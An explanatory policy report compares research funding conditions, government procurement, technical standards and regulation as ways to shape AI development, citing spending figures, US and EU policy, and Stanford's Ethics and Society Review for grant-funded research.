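# Public policy tools for shaping AI development: research funding, government purchasing, standards and regulation

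## The four tools and where AI development is open to them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to make predictions, recognise patterns or produce content such as text and images. Companies build most of it. Governments seldom build AI themselves, but they have some influence over how it develops because they fund research, buy finished systems, help write technical standards and pass laws. These tools differ in whom they bind and when they take effect, so anyone who wants to change how a particular system works has to know which ones can affect it.

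### What the tools are

A *funding condition* is something a researcher or institution must do to receive or keep a grant. For example, a health agency might pay for a new diagnostic model only if the team publishes the model's error rates for different groups of patients.

*Public procurement* is the process by which a government buys goods and services from outside suppliers. In April 2025, for example, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, directed them to include terms on privacy and the use of government data in their AI contracts. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes this directive.

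A *technical standard* is a published, agreed specification for a product, a test or a process. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies issued in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its work with AI.

*Regulation* means binding rules that a public authority can enforce. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute.

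A researcher can turn down a grant and a company can decline to bid for a contract, so funding conditions and procurement terms bind only those who accept the money. The government's leverage therefore depends on how much they want the money compared with the burden of meeting the conditions. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. Regulation binds everyone within its scope, including firms that take no public money.

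### The stages of an AI system

GAO divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring, and notes that developers often move back and forth between these phases. A finer division is more useful for policy because different people make the decisions at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Tools that act there most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists work out methods, datasets and measurements | Funding conditions |
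| Training | A developer runs data through a model until it performs the task | Regulation; funding conditions where a grant pays for the work |
| Testing | The developer or an outside body measures how well the model performs | Technical standards; laws and contracts that require tests |
| Release | The developer decides who may have the model, and on what terms | Regulation |
| Purchase | A buyer states its needs, compares offers and signs a contract | Procurement |
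| Use | People rely on the system, and someone monitors it | Regulation; contract terms; standards for running an organisation |

Training gives a model most of its abilities, but grants have little influence over it. In machine learning, the approach behind nearly all current systems, the computer infers rules from a large body of examples, the training set, rather than following rules written by programmers. For the biggest models, this takes more computing power than a university can usually afford. GAO, citing Stanford, reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024. Stanford HAI has since put the 2025 share at 91.6%, with 87 of 95 models from industry, one from academia and the rest from collaborations and other bodies. The research group Epoch AI picks the models on this list by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation, so the figures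 describe the leading edge and not AI as a whole. They also show who trained the models, not who developed the methods used in them, so a public funder with almost no influence over training may still have a good deal of influence over research.

Developers test a trained model on a separate set of examples, which should be large enough to give statistically meaningful results and should resemble the data as a whole. Each developer can decide for itself what to measure and what score is good enough, or a technical standard can settle both questions for the whole industry.

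How developers release a model matters to policy because some kinds of release are hard to undo. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to a model while the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can still change the model or cut off a customer. The next most common choice was publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, with no restrictions on use. Anyone can then run or alter a copy, so a rule that takes effect only after release has to be enforced against far more people.

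A US federal purchase has three phases. Officials first define what they need and write the *solicitation*, the document that states those needs and invites suppliers to bid. They then evaluate the offers, negotiate and choose a supplier. After the award, they oversee the supplier's performance, which for AI includes monitoring whether the model becomes less reliable over time.

### Steering what companies build and controlling how people use it

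A requirement on how a model is built applies wherever the model is used. SB 53 applies to a large developer whether its customers are hospitals, schools or advertising firms. A requirement on use covers only one setting, but legislators can tailor it to a particular harm. Utah's Mental Health Chatbot Act, also from 2025, requires disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, bans advertising within the chat and prohibits sharing users' personal data. The act does not cover the same model when it is used in a coding assistant.

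Regulation can do either job, and the European Union's AI Act does both. Since February 2025 it has banned certain uses of AI, including some kinds of predictive policing and emotion recognition. Since August 2025 it has also placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as assessing the risks of the most powerful ones.

Each of the other tools influences some parts of AI development more than others. A funding condition steers what a research team does during a project, but has little influence on outsiders who later use the published method to build a product. A government buyer can control how its own staff use a system, but its purchase changes what other customers get only if the supplier decides to alter the product for everybody. That would be a *spillover*, a change that reaches buyers, products or firms the tool did not directly cover, and it should not be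 assumed without evidence. The effect of a technical standard depends on its content. A *performance standard* sets a measurable result that the product must reach, so it affects what engineers build. ISO/IEC 42001 is a *management-system standard*, which concerns how an organisation runs its processes, so a company could follow it fully and still sell a mediocre model.

Suppliers can also try to control how their tools are used. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to allow its tools to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld a designation of this kind in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Contract terms about use are negotiated,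 and the government is sometimes the side that wants fewer restrictions.

### How the tools connect

A law can cite a standard. Legislators can rarely specify how to test a dataset for errors, and any method they wrote into law would become outdated. The AI Act therefore sets general requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has reviewed a harmonised standard and listed it in the EU's official journal, companies that follow it can gain a legal presumption that they meet the matching parts of the Act.

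The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, do not match the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires, and requested a new standard instead. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply with the Act but does not give them a presumption of conformity.

A contract can also require compliance with a standard. A city buying a benefits chatbot could require the supplier to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which would make a voluntary standard binding on that supplier. Public testing can also inform purchasing. Smith (2026), in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*, reports that a centre in the US Commerce Department plans to evaluate AI for government use with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many purchases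 for other agencies.

Laws and contracts both need measurements, and grants can pay to develop them. US federal AI research includes standards, benchmarks (common tests for comparing systems) and evaluation methods, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual account of federal computing research. The European Commission gives grants to standards organisations for work on the AI Act. It also points to StandICT.eu, a programme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts for work in international standards bodies. That averages less than €8,000 each for work that can take years.

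The tools can also work against one another, as when a government puts conditions on funding to counter regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to review state AI laws and potentially withhold federal funding from states whose laws conflict with national policy. According to Stanford HAI, the order does not affect states' authority over their own AI procurement, so a state that hesitates to legislate can still set terms for the AI it buys.

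### Who holds each tool

Legislators pass statutes, and government agencies write much of the detail and enforce it. People outside government can respond to draft rules or testify, and they don't need an engineering degree to do so. A nurse or benefits adviser who can describe exactly how a system failed someone brings evidence that a developer may not have. In the US Congress, the number of witnesses at AI-related hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI found that 37% of the 2025 witnesses came from industry and 15% from academia.

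Grant officers at public funders control the conditions attached to funding. In the United States, about 79% of federal AI grant money in 2024 came from two bodies, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health. Staff without technical training can draft the conditions, ask applicants to identify people the work might harm, and check later whether the researchers did what they promised.

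Purchasing staff control procurement, within policy set above them. In the US federal government, that policy comes largely from OMB, and the Chief AI Officers Council coordinates between agencies. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) compared 17 council members under President Biden with nine under President Trump. They found a shift from a broad mix of backgrounds towards security, cyber and operational experience. They argue that risk management, which used to set the conditions for adoption, now supports faster adoption.

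At lower levels, much of the work is not technical. OMB wants purchasing teams to include people who know privacy, civil rights, budgeting and law as well as computing. *Is your government ready to buy AI?*, a guide from the Open Contracting Partnership, which works on public purchasing, advises procurement staff to learn the basics of AI because many of the risks appear only once a contract is running. It also urges them to involve technology staff and the eventual users early. A purchasing officer can insist on plain answers about what the system is for, who will check its output and what happens to the data when the contract ends.

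Standards committees are the least familiar of these settings. The main one for the AI Act is JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its members come from industry, academia and civil society, and experts join by applying through a national standards body. European Commission officials attend meetings and comment on quality but do not draft the standards. Lawyers and consumer advocates can contribute on matters such as human oversight or information for users, where the hard part is often saying clearly what a person needs to know.

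### The scale of public and private money

Private investment in AI is far larger than public spending. Stanford HAI counted $581.7 billion in worldwide corporate investment in AI in 2025, more than double the year before. Of this, $344.7 billion was private investment such as venture capital, $285.9 billion of which went to companies in the United States. These totals cover deals and share sales, so they leave out what established technology firms spend on AI from their own revenue.

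The best official US figures on public research funding come from the National Science and Technology Council. Its tables add up to about $3.9 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025. Private investment in US AI companies in 2025 was roughly 68 times the federal research budget for AI. The president's request for fiscal 2026 was lower, at $2.8 billion, though the council notes that final spending tends to exceed requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) puts that year's request for all federal research and development at about $181.4 billion, so AI made up about 1.6% of it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, would receive only about $54 million of the $2.8 billion requested for AI.

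The outlook for federal research funding in 2027 is mixed. Scientific American (2026) reported in January that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, expected overall funding to fall but pledged $5 billion for AI in science. The April budget proposal included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10% cut to research outside defence (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*).

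Government purchasing is harder to count. Denford and colleagues searched for federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI and found 1,743 between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, but that includes work the government may never order. Stanford HAI used a different method and found about $0.8 billion in AI contracts and similar agreements for 2024, plus $5.05 billion in grants. The two sets of figures cover different periods and kinds of record, so comparing them doesn't show a trend.

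Even the larger count is a small share of total federal contract spending, which should pass $1 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to a Bloomberg Government analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026). The $7.2 billion averages a little under $3 billion a year, or about 0.3% of that total. In Britain, the Open Contracting Partnership counted 521 public AI contracts worth £1.17 billion in 2025, twice the previous year's spending.

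The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value that Denford and colleagues found, which leaves around $1.1 billion for all other federal agencies combined. A single civilian agency that asks a leading AI company to change its product is therefore a minor customer. Small buyers can combine their demand through *cooperative purchasing*, in which one government negotiates a contract that others may use without seeking new bids.

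China does not fit this pattern well. Its private AI investment was only $12.4 billion in 2025, but Stanford HAI cites an estimate that state-backed investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. A government that owns part of a company can influence it in ways that a US or EU grant officer cannot.

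## Choosing which tool to use

A public body that wants to influence AI first needs a reason to think that companies left to themselves would take it in a worse direction. It then has to decide what should change, who could change it and how much leverage it has over them. It also has to weigh how quickly and precisely each tool would work and how long its effects would last. Economists disagree about how often governments have such a reason to intervene, and their arguments also help show which tool suits which problem.

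### The economic case for steering

Most economists support public funding of research because companies capture only part of the benefit of what they discover. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) argues that the market can get the direction of research wrong as well as the amount, although many economists would let the market decide the direction. In the paper's model, companies and scientists choose the more profitable of two technologies that do similar jobs, such as machines that replace workers and tools that make workers more productive. Past advances in one technology can also make further advances in it easier, so an early preference for one can grow.

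Profit is a poor guide to a machine's overall benefit when part of the cost falls on someone else. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and could earn only $17 elsewhere. A machine that does the job for $18 an hour saves the employer $2 an hour and costs the worker $3, so together they are $1 worse off. The employer still buys the machine, which gives inventors a reason to design more like it.

Acemoglu estimated how large such distortions are. Using patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015, he found that the best ratio of automation to other technologies was 18% below the actual one, with a welfare loss of about 1% of consumption. These figures depend heavily on how many workers earn more than they could elsewhere. If only half of them do, the gap shrinks to 9% and the welfare loss to 0.2%. In energy, where he counted only climate damage within the United States, the best ratio of fossil-fuel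 to clean innovation was roughly half the actual one. The patents predate today's AI, so these estimates support the general argument better than they support any particular AI policy.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, start from inequality. If a government could redistribute income at no cost, it should let technology maximise output and then share the proceeds. Real governments can't do this, so they may want technology itself to raise the earnings of poorer people. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in an earlier draft of the paper, work out the extreme case in which the government cannot redistribute at all. In simplified notation, it should adjust technology until

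Σ θᵢ × uᵢ′ × eᵢ = 0

Here θᵢ is the weight the government gives to person i, uᵢ′ is how much an extra dollar is worth to that person, and eᵢ is how much a small further change in technology would raise or lower that person's earnings. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, so the government would give up some total output for a technology that raises low wages.

The 2026 version adds that steering does more good where safety nets work badly, and that its benefits grow only up to a point as technology makes labour less valuable. Beyond that point they shrink, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Steering AI for the sake of wages may therefore make sense only for a period.

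### Objections to steering

One objection to steering AI is that officials don't know enough. Goldschlag (2025), in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, recalls that the inventor of the laser was still calling it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964. To discourage AI that replaces workers for little gain, officials would have to predict whether people will use a tool as a helper or a replacement, how much it will raise output and what later inventions it will make possible. Automatic telephone switches put many operators out of work, but they also led to the digital switches used in modern telecommunications. Goldschlag would rather help displaced workers than try to choose the technology.

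Korinek and Stiglitz find that, in the case they consider more plausible, a government trying to raise wages should, counterintuitively, favour innovations that make capital more productive over ones that make labour more productive. When machines can do more, the workers needed alongside them become scarcer and can earn more.

Acemoglu replies that governments can act on harms they can measure without picking winners. A carbon tax, for example, requires an estimate of the damage from carbon but not a forecast of which battery will succeed. This is a good answer for AI harms that are measurable now, such as a diagnostic model's error rates for different groups of patients, but a weaker one for AI's effect on employment, which nobody can measure before the technology spreads. The objection about picking winners is also weaker against grants and government purchasing. Goldschlag accepts that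 grants have long shaped innovation, and a public buyer mainly has to know its own needs.

Large companies may also capture the process. Goldschlag warns that a few AI developers know far more than their regulators and could end up with rules that keep out smaller rivals, particularly where the goals are hard to define. Acemoglu concedes that corruption and politics ruined much past industrial policy. The best reply is that doing nothing leaves the same companies in charge. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, employers with power over wages choose technologies that increase that power. A specific requirement is also harder to manipulate than a broad goal. But it can still be too expensive for small firms, so officials should find out what it would cost them before adopting it.

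The third worry is that AI work will move abroad. The risk depends on what the requirement applies to. A rule about training models in France gives a company a reason to train them elsewhere, but a rule about selling models in France applies wherever they were trained, so a company that wants French customers can't avoid it by moving its laboratory to Singapore. Purchase terms work the same way. Governments can therefore reduce the risk by attaching requirements to sale or use. Some risk remains, because a company may decide that a small market isn't worth the trouble, and a researcher with offers from abroad may turn down a grant that comes with requirements.

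### Naming the change and finding who can make it

Calls to steer AI are often too vague to act on. The British think tank IPPR, in *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), wants governments to steer AI "towards public value". Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, consider nine directions for policy, including tax reform and antitrust enforcement. The economist Joshua Gans responded in *WTF is pro worker AI* that he still did not know what "pro-worker AI" meant after reading the paper. A grant or purchasing officer would have the same difficulty.

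A usable goal names a decision and a result that someone can check. For example, a city might require its new benefits chatbot to answer questions as accurately in Spanish as in English before it goes live. Several parties could achieve this. The developer of the underlying model could train it on more Spanish text. The company that built the chatbot could test its Spanish answers and block topics it handles badly. City staff could refer Spanish speakers to a human adviser. The city's contract binds the chatbot company directly but the model developer only indirectly, if at all, so the city has much less leverage over the developer. If the chatbot company can solve the problem, the city doesn't need to influence the developer.

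Policymakers also need to check whether a policy tool covers the decision they want to influence. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that staff could obtain free or cheap AI tools without the usual purchasing checks, which apply only above certain costs. Contract terms will not affect a chatbot that an employee signs up for at no charge, so a city that wants to control the use of such tools needs rules for its own staff.

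Federal purchasing policy has gaps too. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on AI contracts, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, does not apply to national security systems or to AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. It also leaves out common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, but it probably does apply if an agency buys such a product mainly for its AI features.

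### Estimating leverage

A supplier motivated by money will accept a new contract term if

margin × contract value + gains from other buyers > cost of the change

The margin is the share of the contract's value that the supplier keeps as profit. The gains from other buyers are any extra profit the change brings in elsewhere. The illustrative figures below assume that the supplier has a 30% margin, the buyer wants a testing programme that costs $500,000, and there are no gains from buyers outside the group.

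| Who asks | Profit at stake | Cost to the supplier | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer with a $1 million contract | $300,000 | $500,000 | Refuse |
| Two such buyers, same programme | $600,000 | $500,000 | Accept |
| Ten such buyers, same programme | $3 million | $500,000 | Accept |
| Ten such buyers, each wanting a different programme | $3 million | $5 million | Refuse |

The last two rows show why buyers' coalitions need common terms. Ten buyers have ten times the leverage of one only if a single change satisfies all of them. A lone buyer could instead offer to pay at least $200,000 more, or ask for a cheaper test that covers only the riskiest uses.

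The profit at stake is what the supplier would lose by refusing. If the supplier knows that the city will sign anyway, because the city's current system is about to fail or no rival exists, the city has no leverage, however large the contract. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they lacked leverage over AI vendors. If the supplier must repeat a test every year, buyers should compare the test's annual cost with the supplier's annual profit.

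Gains from other buyers are the hardest part to estimate. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) suggests that federal terms may spread because vendors rarely keep separate standards for public and private customers, but gives no data. A cautious buyer would count these gains as zero unless the supplier can name other customers who want the same change. Some suppliers care about more than money, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

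The same reasoning applies to a grant and its conditions. A company facing a new law weighs the cost of complying against the loss of all its sales in the jurisdiction, plus any penalties. If the supplier above sells $50 million a year in one state at the same margin, it could lose $15 million a year in profit there. A law can therefore lead a company to make expensive changes that no single contract could.

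### Acting early or late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem of timing now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). A hospital that has spent three years training its staff to use a diagnostic tool will not readily replace it, even if a better one exists.

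Control is still possible despite the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of experience, mainly with environmental and safety risks. Governments did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process released pollutants with familiar chemistry. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where engineers could build in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. They struggled with technologies whose capabilities were broad and poorly defined, and with risks that depended on how people responded to an invention.

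General-purpose AI has both of those difficult features, but many of the harms it can do are familiar. A chatbot that reveals medical records does the same damage as an insecure database that leaks them. Officials can require protection against harms of this kind now, without waiting for evidence about AI, while suppliers are still designing their products and buyers can still choose between them.

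For unfamiliar harms, it is sensible to start with steps that produce knowledge, such as paying for measurements or requiring companies to report incidents. Collingridge also favoured choices that could be reversed cheaply. When people could not tell in advance what a mistake would cost to fix, he preferred options with low fixed costs. For a public buyer, that might mean a one-year pilot with the right to move its data to another supplier, instead of a ten-year contract.

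Waiting is least risky when people can undo the harm. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cut their emissions later, which worked tolerably well because much of the damage was not permanent. Releasing a model's weights is much harder to undo, so a government that wants to influence a release has to act beforehand, even though it will know less than it would like.

### Speed and precision

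Grant rules and purchase terms are usually the quickest tools to adopt because a single agency can write them, but they can be slow to take effect. OMB's purchasing memorandum, issued on April 3, 2025, applies only to solicitations issued at least 180 days later and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew or extend them. A five-year contract signed in the summer of 2025 without such an option could run until 2030 on its original terms.

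Standards committees often need years to reach agreement, and the European standards for the AI Act have fallen behind schedule. Legislatures usually take years too, though they sometimes move quickly after a scandal. Once a law passes, companies often get time to comply.

A precise tool affects the decision that needs to change and leaves others alone. A contract can specify one chatbot, the two languages it must handle and the test score it must reach. A grant condition can apply to a single project. A law has to describe a class of systems in words that a court can apply, so it will cover some harmless products and miss some harmful ones. A standard can be exact about how to run a test, but anyone who relies on it still has to check that the test measures what they care about. A city worried about its own chatbot should therefore start with the contract, but a legislature needs a law if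 it is worried about every benefits chatbot in the country.

### How long the change lasts

A president can undo an executive order by signing another, so policy made this way may not last. President Biden signed a broad executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The order he used to revoke it rescinded 78 presidential orders and memoranda at once, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

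The revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under the order. A second Trump order three days later began a review of those actions, according to Brookings. In April 2025 OMB replaced both of its Biden-era AI memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it.

Much of the content survived. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and keep inventories of how they use AI. For uses with serious consequences, they still had to test systems before deployment, assess the impact and monitor performance. But OMB dropped election infrastructure from its examples of high-impact uses and moved the deadline for meeting the risk requirements from December 2024 to April 2026. It also barred suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and told agencies to favour American AI. The Brookings commentary found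 the continuity more striking than the change. Agencies can, however, use the same offices and procedures for a different purpose, and Denford and colleagues argue that this has happened with risk management.

The purchasing memorandum had support that the executive order lacked. In the Advancing American AI Act, Congress had directed OMB to develop a way of aligning AI contracts with federal guidance. The new administration could rewrite the terms, but it could not lawfully leave agencies with none. It also helped that the Biden policies had built on principles Trump signed in 2020. One case can't show whether the statute or the shared principles mattered more, but someone drafting a purchasing policy would do well to find a statute that requires one and to include aims that the other party already supports.

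The memoranda also bind only agencies. To bind suppliers, officials usually have to put the terms into federal acquisition rules or contracts. The terms of a signed contract generally remain in force until the contract ends or the parties change it, even if the policy behind them no longer applies.

A grant rule is about as easy to undo as a purchasing policy. The funder can drop it from the next round, although existing awards usually keep their conditions. Politicians cannot revoke an international standard, because the committee that wrote it decides whether to revise or withdraw it. A government can stop citing the standard, but companies that have reorganised their work around it may keep following it.

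A statute is the hardest of the four to repeal because that takes another vote of the legislature, but it can still happen quickly. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included a large climate programme. By 2025 a new Congress had cut large parts of the act, as the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Up in 2029* (2026) recounts.

A long-lasting requirement is only an advantage if it is right. Because AI changes quickly, a law that requires the same testing method for ten years could do more harm than one that lapses. This is another reason for a statute to state the duty and leave the method to standards, as the EU's AI Act does.

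| | Funding condition | Procurement term | Technical standard | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it affects** | Researchers who take the grant | Suppliers that want the contract | Firms that adopt it, or that need it for a contract or law | Everyone within its scope |
| **Leverage** | Value of the grant to the researcher | Profit on the contract, multiplied when buyers share terms | Little, unless a law, contract or customers demand it | Access to the whole market, plus penalties |
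| **Speed** | Next funding round | Months for new contracts, years for some existing ones | Usually years | Usually years |
| **Precision** | High, for one project | High, for one system | Exact about method, across a whole type of product | Broad, with some errors at the edges |
| **Best time to use it** | While researchers are still choosing methods | Before the buyer depends on the supplier | Once experts know what to measure | When the harm is familiar, or serious and hard to reverse |
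| **Who can undo it** | The funder, for the next round | The agency, for the next contract | The committee, though governments can stop citing it | The legislature, by passing another law |

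## Making ethics review a condition of research funding

Researchers at US universities who want to study people usually first need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether a study treats its participants ethically. This system grew out of a condition on public research money, so funders have changed how researchers work this way before. But IRBs cover little of what worries people about AI. Since 2020, Stanford University has tried to address more of these concerns with a second review, which researchers must complete before they receive certain grants. Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to adopt a looser version of the idea by August 2024, but NSF missed the deadline.

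### What review boards leave out

The principles behind today's institutional review boards (IRBs) come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left Black men untreated for decades. Federal regulations called the Common Rule put those principles into practice. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that most AI research falls outside the Common Rule because the rule covers research about human subjects, and many boards decide that a project about an algorithm doesn't qualify. Even when a board reviews an AI project, under the rule it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

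Suppose a team trains a model on old rental records to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent. An IRB might ask whether the records identify anyone, and if they don't, it may have nothing more to review. It would not consider the effects on people landlords later turn away because of the model's predictions, since those people never took part in the research.

Bernstein and colleagues saw an advantage in creating a new panel rather than widening the IRB's job. Detailed federal rules govern how IRBs work, which can turn ethics into paperwork, whereas a new panel could change its methods as it learned. They also considered approaches that do not depend on funding. Checklists and drop-in advice sessions are voluntary, so they mostly reach researchers who already care about ethics. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss ethics in the papers they submitted.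 But a team submits a paper after it has chosen its data, built its model and run its tests, while it applies for a grant before making most of those decisions.

### How Stanford's review works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) depends on a partnership with a funder, the university's AI institute (HAI). The institute runs one competition for a few large grants and another for many small "seed" grants. The ESR has leverage because nearly all researchers need funding, whereas most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without review by an institutional review board (IRB).

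Applicants first write a statement of a page or more and submit it with the proposal. In the first part, they describe the main risks to the society the research is aimed at, to groups within that society and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how they have built these principles into their research design. The ESR added the second part after early applicants named possible harms and then argued that these harms were unlikely.

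The institute then judges scientific merit as usual. It sends the ethics panel only the proposals it wants to fund, so the panel does not spend time on projects that would be rejected anyway.

The panel consists of Stanford faculty from fields including computer science, medicine, anthropology and philosophy. At least two members read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one who brings a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers never see the score. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores and decides which teams must respond before it will support them.

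All applicants receive the comments. Those who must respond deal with one of the panel's chairs, because the comments are anonymous and the reviewers who wrote them may be the applicants' colleagues. The applicants and the chair exchange emails, and meet if they aren't getting closer to agreement. The panel looks for reasonable safeguards and accepts that some risk will remain.

Once the panel is satisfied, it recommends the project and the institute releases the money. The panel can advise against funding as a last resort, but the institute insisted on keeping the final decision. The design also includes a yearly check as part of each team's grant report.

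For example, the panel reviewing a large proposal for AI tutoring systems asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers and whether the data would include a wide range of students. It also warned that a system that learns to keep as many students enrolled as possible might focus on those who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. In response, the researchers agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, test them with diverse groups of students and work with experts in educational equity throughout.

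The panel sometimes accepted weaker commitments. A team developing a sensor to measure stress at work acknowledged that oppressive employers might use it for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. After a meeting with a chair, the team agreed to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. Anyone can check whether the team keeps that promise, but it would not stop a company from selling a version without those features.

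### What the first year's results can support

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. The panel asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams (29%) to respond at least once. It eventually supported every project, which could mean that the teams dealt with the problems or that the panel was lenient.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants. Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects replied, and the published charts show 26 individual answers. Fifteen of the 26 (58%) agreed at least somewhat that the review had influenced the design of their project. All 26 were willing to go through the review again, though about eight only if a funder required it. The survey left out the six large grants, where the panel had asked every team for a response.

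The effect looked smaller in interviews with 16 of the researchers than in the survey, where 58% of respondents reported some influence. Four interviewees could name something specific that they had changed, and two of those described major changes, one of which was an engineering team reorganising its research around privacy. Six said it was too early to point to a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five reported no change, and the last had already collected the data that the panel was concerned about.

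Neither figure shows how much the review changed. Nobody recorded what the researchers had planned before the review, and there was no comparison group of similar projects that had no review. A researcher who added privacy protections might have done so anyway after talking to a colleague. Some applicants had chosen this grant programme because of the ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most. People may tend to speak well of a scheme that their colleagues run. Nobody from 12 of the projects answered the survey. If one person from each had reported no influence, the share would have fallen from 58% to 39%. The institute could have learned more by choosing at random which approved proposals went to the panel and then asking outsiders to compare the projects a year later.

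The panel's written comments are better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised at least one risk that the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants wrote most often about unrepresentative data (18 statements), while panellists most often added harm to particular groups (11 cases). This is good evidence that outside readers notice risks that researchers miss, but it doesn't show that the harms would have occurred or that the projects became safer.

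The panel was also much better at finding problems than solving them, and it proposed specific safeguards for only six of the 35 projects. One medical researcher complained that the review had not helped with the hard part, which was deciding how serious a concern was and whether the benefits outweighed it. Several others asked for examples or training.

The ESR later rewrote its form to include common questions and sample answers. A letter to NSF from Stanford HAI (2024) describes a case where this seems to have helped. A team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised, from an example on the form, that someone could use its tool to design poisons. The team promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor its use. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and found the existing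 guidance inadequate. They went back to the ESR, which started work on its own guidance for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds. Bias was an issue in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and privacy in 45%. These percentages don't measure how often the research did harm or how often the review prevented it. A funder can still use them to design a form that covers the most common issues. If four projects in five raise the same issue, the funder can ask every applicant about it on the form, which leaves the panel more time for unusual risks.

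### Congress's instruction to the National Science Foundation

NSF would test the idea on a far larger scale. It receives about 43,000 proposals a year, in every field of science and engineering, and makes about 8,300 awards, according to its notice about application rules, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law on August 9, 2022, gave NSF's director 24 months to revise the instructions for applicants so that proposals would have to include "ethical and societal considerations". NSF would then have to weigh these when it reviewed proposals. The section now appears in the U.S. Code as *42 U.S.C. § 19052 (Research ethics)*.

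Congress left room for applicants and NSF to do very little. The duty applies only "where such considerations are applicable", and these considerations affect funding decisions only as far as the director thinks necessary. Applicants may describe foreseeable risks and a plan to reduce them, or simply state that none are apparent. The section sets no penalty for researchers who answer carelessly or for NSF if it misses the deadline.

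The deadline passed on August 9, 2024. NSF published a request for public comment on August 27 and followed it with a *Dear Colleague Letter* (2024) to researchers on September 9. NSF asked which kinds of research might cause harm, how to weigh risks against benefits and how to include such questions in its review of proposals. The comment period closed on November 15.

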